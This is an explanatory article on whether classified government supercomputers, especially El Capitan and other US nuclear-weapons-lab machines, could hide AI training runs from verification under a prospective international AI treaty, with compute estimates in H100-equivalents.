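# Weapons-lab and intelligence-agency supercomputers as undeclared AI training capacity

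## What counts as undeclared AI training capacity, and how it is measured

Undeclared AI training capacity is computing power that a party to an agreement on artificial intelligence has not reported, or has reported without accounting for its use. No international agreement limits AI training today, but researchers have outlined several. Many of these would monitor computation, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. A hall full of chips with its own power supply is much harder to hide than algorithms and data, which fit on a rack of disks.

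Secure government sites (weapons laboratories, intelligence facilities and military installations whose computing is classified or closed to outsiders) have housed very large computers for decades, and the reasons for the secrecy mostly predate modern AI. A state that signed a limit on AI training would have to give some account of these machines, and the other signatories would have to decide how much of it to believe.

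### Hidden, opaque and exempt sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, sets out what a "Verifier", which could be a state or an international body, would have to establish. Owners of large clusters declare what they own and what they do with it. The Verifier must then confirm that the declared uses are real and permitted, and that there are no other uses. The paper distinguishes two kinds of undeclared use, and the distinction matters for government machines. A state might run undeclared work on a cluster it has declared, or it might own a cluster it never declared.

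A hidden site is the plainest example of an undeclared cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal computers sunk on the seabed. Hidden sites are harder to find when an agreement sets a lower compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, or the size of cluster, above which its rules apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that small facilities are more numerous and look like ordinary buildings. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts (MW), which covers only buildings labeled "data center".

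An opaque site is a known site whose use is unknown. For example, the public TOP500 (2026) ranking lists the chips and power draw of El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, but the machine's nuclear-weapons work is secret.

An exempt site is one that the agreement itself excludes from some or all oversight. If a treaty required every party to list its large clusters but excused those that serve nuclear deterrence from reporting what they run, a laboratory could train a model on a declared machine and no inspector would have the right to ask about it. Exemptions can also rest on technical grounds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose excluding facilities that could not support a large training run because they have too few AI accelerators (chips built for the matrix arithmetic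 of AI) or none at all. They also acknowledge that distributed training, which links chips in different places into a single run, might let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a training run that none could do alone.

Most weapons laboratories are opaque sites, as El Capitan is. Their addresses have been public for decades, and governments often announce the machines they buy, but outsiders don't know what the machines are used for. This classification can change. A laboratory with a well-known supercomputer might install an unreported cluster in the next hall, which Baker and colleagues treat as an undeclared cluster inside a known data center. If the laboratory does declare its workload, for example as physics simulation, the Verifier instead has to check that the claimed non-AI use of AI chips is genuine.

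A few secret machines could matter even beside a much larger commercial industry, because a state bent on cheating will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the detection rate of a whole regime as roughly that of its weakest part. (They add that small violations in several places could add up to a large one, and suggest halving the thresholds for each part as a buffer.) By that logic, strict accounting at commercial data centers does little good if a weapons laboratory has enough capacity for the forbidden run and no accounting at all. This argument depends on the laboratory having enough capacity, which has to be measured for each site.

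### The size of a training run

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The total is a simple product:

*training computation = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization × seconds*

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it delivers during a training run. It is below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

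Take 10,000 Nvidia H100s running for 90 days. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Its rated peak is 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about half that, 990 teraFLOP/s, in 16-bit arithmetic. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. Assume 16-bit training and a utilization of 40 percent:

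*10,000 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8×10⁶ ≈ 3×10²⁵ FLOP*

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the result if utilization stayed the same, which it may not. The estimate is therefore accurate to within about a factor of two, and most of the uncertainty comes from how the run uses the chips rather than how many there are.

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The example falls between these two thresholds.

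Halving the number of chips doubles the training time, so 5,000 H100s would need 180 days for the same run. A cluster of 10,000 that spent half its hours on other work would also need 180 days. This second case is troublesome at an opaque site, because a machine could do its official job and train a model in the remaining time. A slow run has the disadvantage that competitors advance in the meantime, but the formula sets no minimum cluster size.

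Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" AI work as thousands of high-end chips running for several months at normal industry utilization. The example meets this definition. They also say that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, because leading developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025. The agreement would then not cover a government cluster of 10,000 chips, so negotiators could remove or restore much of the secure-site problem by changing the threshold.

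### H100-equivalents

Chips differ in speed, so the common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI computes it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rating for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic.

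*How to Catch a GPU* gives the world's stock as 20.2 million "chips", but the underlying Epoch AI figure is in H100e, so the number of physical chips could be quite different.

More seriously, H100e is a ratio of specifications on paper, and Epoch AI describes it as an imperfect proxy. It leaves out memory, and a chip that cannot hold enough of the model or fetch numbers fast enough sits idle however high its rating. It also leaves out networking. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results continually, so 10,000 H100e in one well-connected hall can do a run that ten agencies with 1,000 each, on networks sealed off from one another, could not easily do together. Nor does it account for software, which takes years to mature and determines how much of the rated speed a programmer can reach. For example, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing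 power by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cautions that the ratings may not reflect real performance.

All of these omissions can make a site look more capable than it is, so an H100e figure for a secure government site is best read as an upper limit on what the site could train.

### Why a supercomputer's rank says little about AI

The best-known public measure of many government supercomputers is their rank on the TOP500 list, which is published twice a year. The list ranks computers by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test that solves a huge system of linear equations in double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. Physics simulations need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI training tolerates larger rounding errors, so it runs at lower precision, using 16 or 8 bits.

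Some chips speed up much more than others at lower precision. An H100 does about 67 teraFLOP/s in double precision and 1,979 at 8 bits, roughly thirty times as many. A general-purpose processor gains far less, so when two machines have the same score on HPL, a double-precision benchmark, one can still be several times more useful for AI than the other.

LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, shows how much a supercomputer's ranking can depend on numerical precision. It entered the TOP500 list in June 2026 at number one, with 2.198 exaFLOP/s in double precision (an exaFLOP/s is a million teraFLOP/s), more than 20 percent ahead of El Capitan. TOP500 also publishes a mixed-precision test, HPL-MxP, which does most of its arithmetic in low precision and then corrects the answer. LineShine reached 7.92 exaFLOP/s on that test and came fourth, behind three machines that it beats in double precision.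 It gained only a factor of 3.6 because it has no accelerators, as Tom's Hardware explained in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Even the mixed-precision test is only a partial guide to AI training capacity, since solving equations is not the same as training a neural network, but it is a better guide than the double-precision test.

A machine's absence from the Top500 list is even weaker evidence of low capacity than a low rank is. The list covers only machines whose owners "happened to submit benchmark results", according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*. LineShine had never appeared on it before taking first place. Most of the giant commercial AI data centers are also missing.

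### From megawatts to chips

A site's electricity use is often easier to find out than its chip count, because substations and cooling plants are visible from above and utilities keep records. Converting between the two starts with a chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously, which is 700 watts for the standard data-center H100. Servers, network equipment and cooling add to this, and Epoch AI puts a data center's total at about twice the chips' own figure. That gives 1.4 kilowatts per H100, or about 140 MW for 100,000 of them. The factor of two is rough, so 130 or 150 MW would be just as defensible.

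One way the calculation can go wrong is by confusing technical load with total facility power. Technical load, which Epoch AI calls IT power, covers the computing hardware but not cooling. To convert it to total facility power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies by about 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

The other is that newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI has disclosed the power of its computing fleet over several years, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* translates the disclosures into H100e. Dividing one by the other gives the last column here:

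| End of year | OpenAI's power | Estimated H100e | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 1.1 kW |

The power figures are rounded, the first one heavily, but the rise in capacity per megawatt is clear enough. A 30 MW government site would hold about 21,000 H100e if its owner had filled it with H100s, and about 27,000 at the average efficiency of OpenAI's fleet in 2025. The site can gain capacity each time its owner replaces the chips, without using more power.

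The conversion also assumes that the building holds AI chips. LineShine draws 42 MW, and an analyst who knew only that would infer about 30,000 H100s, but it has no accelerators. Power sets an upper bound for an opaque site, and an estimate also requires knowing what hardware is inside.

### The frontier in late 2026

Developers of leading models seldom publish how much computation they used for training, and the outside estimates are getting old. Those estimates are about 2×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 5×10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The GPT-4 figure is close to the worked example. The hardware now available can support larger training runs than either model's.

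As of November 2026, the largest AI data center by power is the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with a technical load of about 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is next at about 946 MW, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. These figures are Epoch AI's estimates of capacity, not actual power draw, and about four in five such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch's catalog usually covers only sites of at least about 100 MW at full buildout, with a lower cutoff outside the United States, so it would generally omit a machine the size of LineShine or El Capitan.

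The sites rank differently by computing power because they use different chips. Colossus 2 has the most in Epoch AI's series, at about 1.1 million H100e. The record for a single site in that series has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Under the worked example's assumptions, all of Colossus 2 could perform about 3×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, though owners usually divide such sites among many jobs.

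Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of that was running, assuming chips enter service three months after they are sold. Five American cloud and internet companies owned over 70 percent of the total. The world's stock has grown considerably since then. By November 2026, the 96 large sites that Epoch AI tracks held 15.8 million H100e, not counting smaller data centers, ITPro reported in *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The 10,000 H100s in the worked example are 0.05 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have a 90 percent interval spanning about a factor of two, so adding or removing a cluster of that size would not visibly change the total.

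## Three views of secret government computing

Even a cluster of 10,000 H100s could break an agreement that set a low limit. People who have thought about secure government sites disagree about how worrying this is. Some verification researchers want no exemption for any government machine. Many people who work in AI think these machines are too few, and too poorly suited to training, to be worth worrying about. An intermediate view is that today's machines matter little, but the gap in verification will grow as commercial capacity moves into classified facilities. These views overlap, and some authors give arguments for more than one.

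### The case for covering every government machine

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They regard AI that outperforms humans at every mental task as an extinction risk. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors to approve any run above 10²². Every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, and the paper's examples of such clusters include "every supercomputer". The article on training allows exceptions, but its examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, not weapons work.

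The low limit is a large part of the case for such wide coverage. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so Scher and colleagues are willing to exclude smaller clusters. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in about three days, and 1,000 in about a month. The cluster size that needs monitoring also shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, so a regime that began by monitoring clusters of 10,000 chips would have to monitor clusters of about 1,100 two years later.

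They also argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on government clusters' tiny share of the world's stock, because a forbidden run needs the same number of chips however many others exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper, makes a similar point about limits on research. It considers classifying what monitored chips are doing, but running a trained model takes relatively few chips, so this method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

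Another view centers on distrust. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with devices that can verify how owners have used the chips. They think this could work even in a military data center with no outside connection, with only a minimal statement of compliance leaving the building. But the devices can't verify the use of chips that lack them, and Aarne and Petrie warn that fear of training in "wholly secret facilities" could keep governments racing in secret. If they are right, a closed weapons laboratory can undermine an agreement even if it runs only physics simulations, because rival governments can't tell that it isn't training AI.

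Governments have a motive to train models in secret. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how the United States might run a secure national project and interviewed more than 100 specialists. A former cyber intelligence operator told them that superintelligence will "be a weapon for all intents and purposes". Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and they want a new data center, possibly gigawatt-scale, with security built in from the start. They are concerned with spies rather than treaties, but a site hardened against Chinese spies would also be hard for Chinese inspectors to enter.

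### How large a national project could get

A government that wanted more computing capacity than its laboratories hold could try to take over private capacity. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), Berg and Ho estimate for Epoch AI what the United States could do this way. They imagine a government-initiated project that pools the private sector's AI resources and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at 0.8 percent, about $244 billion.

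Their first method starts from the budget. They take the Apollo figure for three years and assume that 80 percent of it goes on hardware. An H100 delivers 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, chips improve on that by a factor of 1.3 each year, and training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) comes to:

*0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP*

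The second method starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho value the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and project purchases averaging about $230 billion a year. Pooling all of it would give around 27 million H100e, more than chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. They estimate that a 100-day training run on these chips would use about 3×10²⁹ FLOP, although 8-bit training at 40 percent utilization would give closer to 1.8×10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times that of the largest run known when they wrote. This would put the country about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the chips under one organization would by itself gain about one year.

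Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 GW of electricity, and they don't expect power to limit it. Companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first, to speed up construction or requisition power from nearby plants. But the 7.4 GW estimate looks too low. It implies about 0.27 kilowatts per H100e, a quarter of what OpenAI's fleet used per H100e at the end of 2025. They assume more efficient chips, but they also seem to multiply power by the 40 percent utilization rate, even though chips waiting for data still draw a good deal of electricity. The project could easily need twice as much power.

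The estimate supports the first view less directly than it may seem to. Berg and Ho say that they are not predicting a national project, and they leave open how secret it would be. In their scenario, the government uses the Defense Production Act to secure electricity. They assume that it can pool the chips, and they acknowledge leaving out the difficulties of obtaining them, including a war over Taiwan that might cut off Nvidia's supply. They also note that developers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one. Nobody could hide computing on this scale, since even 7.4 GW is six or seven times the load of the largest AI data center in late 2026. Berg and Ho describe a country openly breaking out of an agreement, but a secret run could be far smaller. A run at a thousandth of their headline figure would use 2×10²⁶ FLOP, 200 times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues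 drafted.

### The case that government machines are too few to matter

Most people who work in AI assume that the leading companies have the best models. Some people outside the field believe that the US government secretly has better ones, usually on the word of someone who can't say how they know. The standard reply is that a secret rival would need a very large number of chips, buildings to put them in, and so much money that somebody would notice it leaving the budget. It would also need staff, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. People who make this argument usually allow that agencies may have small models for particular military jobs, or versions of commercial models with fewer safety restrictions, but they don't think either would put the government ahead.

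*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures for this side, covering about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. Governments and universities owned about 60 percent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 15 percent in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent. The largest machine in 2019 was Summit, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer chips and more than 50 times the performance. Another Oak Ridge machine, Frontier, still led as recently as June 2023. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to money. Commercial models attracted investment, which bought larger machines, and these produced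 models that attracted more users.

These figures cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues think this probably makes the shift look smaller than it was, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. That is a fair assumption for Summit and Frontier, but not for an intelligence agency's machines. A dataset built from public announcements will miss a classified machine, so the 15 percent is little evidence of what agencies keep secret. The figures do show how much private capacity a secret project would have to match.

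The government's own behavior also provides some evidence. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the military's use of Anthropic's models, and the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), insiders said that Anthropic's AI was far better for warfare than anything else on the market and that competitors might need months to come close. The dispute would have mattered less to the Pentagon if it had an equally good model of its own. Harris and Harris, who want a national project, likewise conclude that the US government lacks a clear picture of what the companies' models can do. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and one agency may not know what another has, but the accounts fit a government that depends on the companies better than one that has overtaken them.

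All of this is evidence against a secret *lead*, but it is weaker evidence against a secret violation, because a state can exceed a training limit without being ahead of anyone. The argument that outsiders would notice the site is also weak, since a state could use a laboratory they already know about.

### The case that the gap will grow

No single author makes the third argument in full, but several have made parts of it. Scher and colleagues come closest. Although they propose a strict treaty, they think that large secret state-run AI facilities "likely don't exist today". They add that this may change as governments recognize how superintelligence would affect the balance of power, and they see that as a reason to reach an agreement early.

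The clearest sign of change is the growth of the classified cloud, meaning commercial data centers cut off from the public internet and accredited for secret government work. Amazon opened the first in 2014. It has since announced it will spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of additional AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction to start in 2026. The customers would get Nvidia's chips and Amazon's own, and services for training and customizing models as well as running them.

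At the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet in 2025, 1.3 GW would support about 1.2 million H100e, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in late 2026. The classified part could be much smaller, because Amazon is dividing the capacity among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, and GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified work. Amazon has not said how much each region will get. But even a tenth of the total would be about 120,000 H100e, twelve times the cluster in the worked example. The plan is also only for "up to" 1.3 GW, so Amazon could build less.

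Fortune (2026) reported that, until Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks. Claude reached those networks through a 2024 deal with Amazon's cloud business and the software contractor Palantir. Such arrangements make ownership a poor guide to what a government can use. Pilz and colleagues make the same caveat about their figures, since public bodies can rent company machines through the cloud.

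If this continues, commercial data centers and secure government sites will become harder to tell apart, and an agreement that exempted classified work would give states a reason to classify more of it. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers off sensitive military sites because inspections there carry a higher risk of exposing unrelated secrets. They think states could adopt such a rule within one or two years. The weakness of the third argument is that agencies may want the new capacity mainly to run models they have bought, in which case little of the growth would be undeclared training.

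### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions, some of which evidence could settle.

- How many AI accelerators do secure government sites hold? The second view depends on the number being small, and the third on its rising.
- Are machines that laboratories bought for physics simulation suited to frontier training?
- Could an agency get ahead of the companies without outsiders knowing, as codebreaking agencies once did?
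- Do agencies train large models or buy them? The same chips can often do both jobs, so present habits are only a partial guide to what a state might do under an agreement.
- How well can outsiders count? Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100e. *How to Catch a GPU* is less confident if the owner is actively hiding the site, and its rough bound leaves on the order of a million H100e worldwide with no known owner.
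- Would states let inspectors in? *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) offers some encouragement, because nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities for international verification, and worries about inspectors getting close to secrets proved manageable. A power station has fewer secrets than a weapons laboratory, however.

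## Supercomputers at the American nuclear-weapons laboratories

The American nuclear-weapons laboratories publish more about their hardware than most secret users of computers do, so a count of the AI accelerators at secure government sites can start with them. The three laboratories are Lawrence Livermore (LLNL) in California, Los Alamos (LANL) in New Mexico, and Sandia, whose main site is also in New Mexico. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's warheads. Their classified machines with published chip counts total between 21,000 and 48,000 H100e. El Capitan, at Livermore, accounts for most of that total and nearly all of the uncertainty.

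### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

The United States ended underground nuclear testing in 1992, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. The laboratories now have to certify warheads without exploding them, using simulations, laboratory experiments and the records of old tests, which NNSA calls stockpile stewardship.

The work never ends, partly because the warheads keep changing. Their plutonium ages, and engineers replace old components with new ones that have never been through an explosive test. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress, covers seven concurrent warhead modernization programs.

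A weapon simulation divides the device into small zones and calculates how pressure, temperature and motion in each zone change over a series of very short time steps. Smaller zones give more detail but require much more computation. Halving their width in all three dimensions produces eight times as many zones and usually requires time steps half as long, so the calculation takes about sixteen times as much work. Designers also need to know how far they can trust the answer, so they run the same simulation many times with slightly different assumptions. LLNL (2026) lists modeling weapons in fine detail and quantifying the uncertainty in their performance as uses for El Capitan.

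The laboratories want so much double-precision arithmetic for their physics calculations. They also get the low-precision speed that matters for AI, because AMD and Nvidia sell the same chips for scientific computing and AI.

### El Capitan

El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer*. Each node has four AMD MI300A chips. Each chip combines ordinary processor cores with a GPU, and the two share 128 gigabytes of memory, so programs don't have to copy data between them. The machine scores 1.809 exaFLOP/s on the HPL benchmark, which placed it second to LineShine in November 2026. It drew 29.69 MW during that test, according to Tom's Hardware.

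Sources disagree slightly about its size. LLNL's hardware guide lists 11,520 nodes (46,080 chips) in 90 cabinets, with a peak power of 36 MW. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, counts 88 cabinets and 45,056 chips as of November 2025, and says the machine started with 87. The peak speed officials quoted at its dedication, 2.79 exaFLOP/s in double precision, matches 87 cabinets. The difference between 87 and 90 cabinets is about 3 percent, which hardly matters for estimating the machine's AI capacity.

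LLNL tested El Capitan on unclassified work before putting any classified data on it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) delivered the computing hardware between March and May 2024. Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list* (2024) reported that LLNL had published an HPL score for a single rack by that June. According to *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), the first users worked on an unclassified network, and LLNL accepted the finished machine in October 2024. The weapons program then ran its main unclassified codes, including Ares, which simulated a light fluid pushing into a heavier one, using 97.5 billion zones. Ares had four times the throughput on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes that it had on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, the laboratory's previous flagship.

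LLNL invited journalists to El Capitan's dedication in January 2025. It let one reporter walk through the machine taking pictures with his phone, although electronics are normally banned in the area, as *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (ServeTheHome, 2025) describes. LLNL moved El Capitan to its classified network in March.

Other weapons-program machines have also moved from open to classified work. NNSA moved Sequoia, an earlier Livermore machine, after researchers had used it for record-breaking open simulations, according to *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*. Los Alamos did the same with Venado in 2025. This order is practical because suppliers' engineers and outside scientists can presumably find faults more easily before secret data arrives. It also means that the best public evidence about a machine's hardware dates from before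 its classified use. Laboratories sometimes still publish results after the move, however. El Capitan's HPL score rose from 1.742 to 1.809 exaFLOP/s in November 2025, eight months after it moved to classified work, when LLNL included another cabinet in the test.

An upgrade that LLNL finished in 2022 gave the site 85 MW of infrastructure for its largest machines, according to Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan*. El Capitan and its smaller sibling Tuolumne need just under 40 MW at peak. If nothing else used the remaining 45 MW, it could support roughly 30,000 to 40,000 additional H100e. The spare capacity has an ordinary explanation, since laboratories like to keep an old machine running while they install its replacement. LLNL, for example, didn't shut down Sierra until October 2025.

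### El Capitan in H100-equivalents

Converting El Capitan to H100e ought to be simple. AMD (2025) rates the MI300A at 1,961 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, almost the same as an H100, so LLNL's chip count gives:

*46,080 × 1,961 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 45,700 H100e*

AMD also lists rates twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros. Using those rates would wrongly double the result, because the H100 figure of 1,979 excludes that feature.

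LLNL's hardware guide implies a much lower number, about 18,400 H100e. It lists the whole machine's speed in half precision (16-bit arithmetic) as 18.2 exaFLOP/s, which is then divided by the H100's 16-bit speed of 990 teraFLOP/s. The listed speed works out at 396 teraFLOP/s per chip, only 40 percent of AMD's 16-bit rating of 981 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 45.2 exaFLOP/s for the machine.

LLNL doesn't explain the gap, but somebody may have used an old specification. AMD rates the MI250X, the previous generation of the chip, at 383 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The MI250X has 220 compute units, the blocks that do the arithmetic, and the MI300A has 228. Scaling 383 by that ratio gives 397, almost exactly LLNL's figure. The match could be a coincidence, and it doesn't account for LLNL's single-precision (32-bit) total, which is also about a third lower than AMD's rating implies. LLNL might instead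 run the chips below their top speed to save power, but this is less likely because it would presumably slow every kind of arithmetic, and LLNL's double-precision total is slightly higher than AMD's rating for ordinary calculations implies.

El Capitan's capacity is therefore between 18,000 and 46,000 H100e, probably nearer the upper end. This range is two to five times the capacity of the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier worked example, and 2 to 4 percent of Colossus 2's.

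### The other weapons-program machines

The table lists the main machines that the three laboratories use or plan to use. The H100e ranges for machines with MI300A chips are based on the same two ratings as El Capitan's range. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Peak power | H100e | Dates | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 46,080 MI300A | 36 MW | 18,000–46,000 | Accepted October 2024 | Classified since March 2025 |
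| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 GH200 | — | 2,600 | Installed 2024 | Classified since 2025 |
| Crossroads | Los Alamos | None | — | Negligible | In use until Mission replaces it | Classified |
| El Dorado | Sandia | 1,536 MI300A | 1.2 MW | 600–1,500 | Ranked by November 2024 | — |
| Sierra | Livermore | Nvidia V100 | — | None left | 2018 to October 2025 | Classified until retirement |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Rubin | — | — | Due 2027–2028 | Classified |
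| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Rubin | — | — | Due 2027–2028 | Unclassified |

Each of Venado's GH200 chips combines a processor with a GPU of the H100's generation, so it counts as about one H100e. Venado also has 920 processor-only chips, which add little. NNSA (2025) says the plan was always to move Venado to a secure network after a period of open science. Venado now runs OpenAI's models on that network, and all three laboratories share the machine. Its secret work includes studying how plutonium ages.

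Crossroads uses general-purpose Intel processors, so it would contribute almost nothing to a training run. Its replacement, Mission, will use Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which are two generations newer than Venado's, and will run "exclusively in the classified space", according to LANL. LANL's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) reports that each Rubin chip has more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's GPUs. LANL doesn't specify the precision, and newer chips gain most at very low precision, so the 8-bit improvement may be smaller.

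The same announcement doesn't give the number of Rubin chips in Mission, which is a serious gap. At 12 H100e per chip, about 3,800 chips would match the upper estimate for El Capitan. The first part of Mission, a small system called Starlight, is due in late 2026 with two racks of 72 chips each. That is up to about 1,700 H100e, but it is little guide to the size of the full machine. HPE promises that Mission will have four times the performance of its predecessor, Crossroads, but this is also little help because Crossroads has no accelerators to compare with.

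Vision is for unclassified research. NVIDIA says that scientists will be able to train models on it before "moving into higher-consequence work". Los Alamos hasn't announced any plan to classify Vision, but Venado also spent its first year on open science before moving to classified work. A Verifier that counted only classified machines would have missed Venado in 2024.

The laboratories also have smaller clusters. *LC User Meeting* (Gonsiorowski, 2025), a presentation to Livermore's computer users, lists two with H100s, Matrix with 112 and RZVector with 64. Users working on AI for national security get priority on RZVector. Neither cluster is on the classified network, and together they would make up less than 2 percent of the worked example's cluster. Another Livermore cluster, Lynx, went into production in June 2026 for stockpile stewardship and other national-security work (Nextgov, *Lynx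 supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*, 2026).

News reports often group these machines with the Energy Department's open-science computers, which can make the secret capacity look larger than it is. Tuolumne is in the same data center as El Capitan and uses the same nodes, but it is unclassified and a tenth of the size, with 4,608 chips. Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne belong to laboratories that serve civilian science and aren't weapons-program machines. Frontier's HPL score is three-quarters of El Capitan's, but its MI250X chips are no faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so each one counts as a fifth of an H100.

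### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department is now buying computers specifically for AI. An executive order in November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, which the department leads. Its goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports. The first year's awards went to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the department's new name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that it is building a system smarter than people.)

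The program involves training models as well as running them. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that the executive order calls for scientific foundation models trained on federal data. These are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The article also describes Lux, the first dedicated Genesis machine, which is at Oak Ridge. Lux has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X chips, which together reach 20 exaFLOP/s at 8-bit precision. That is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, almost exactly the size of the cluster in the worked example, although Lux ranks only 14th on the TOP500 list.

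Lux is an open machine that serves scientific users. About half of its time is for Genesis. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reported that the other half goes to AMD under a partnership with the department. Oak Ridge expects to receive a larger machine, Discovery, in 2028.

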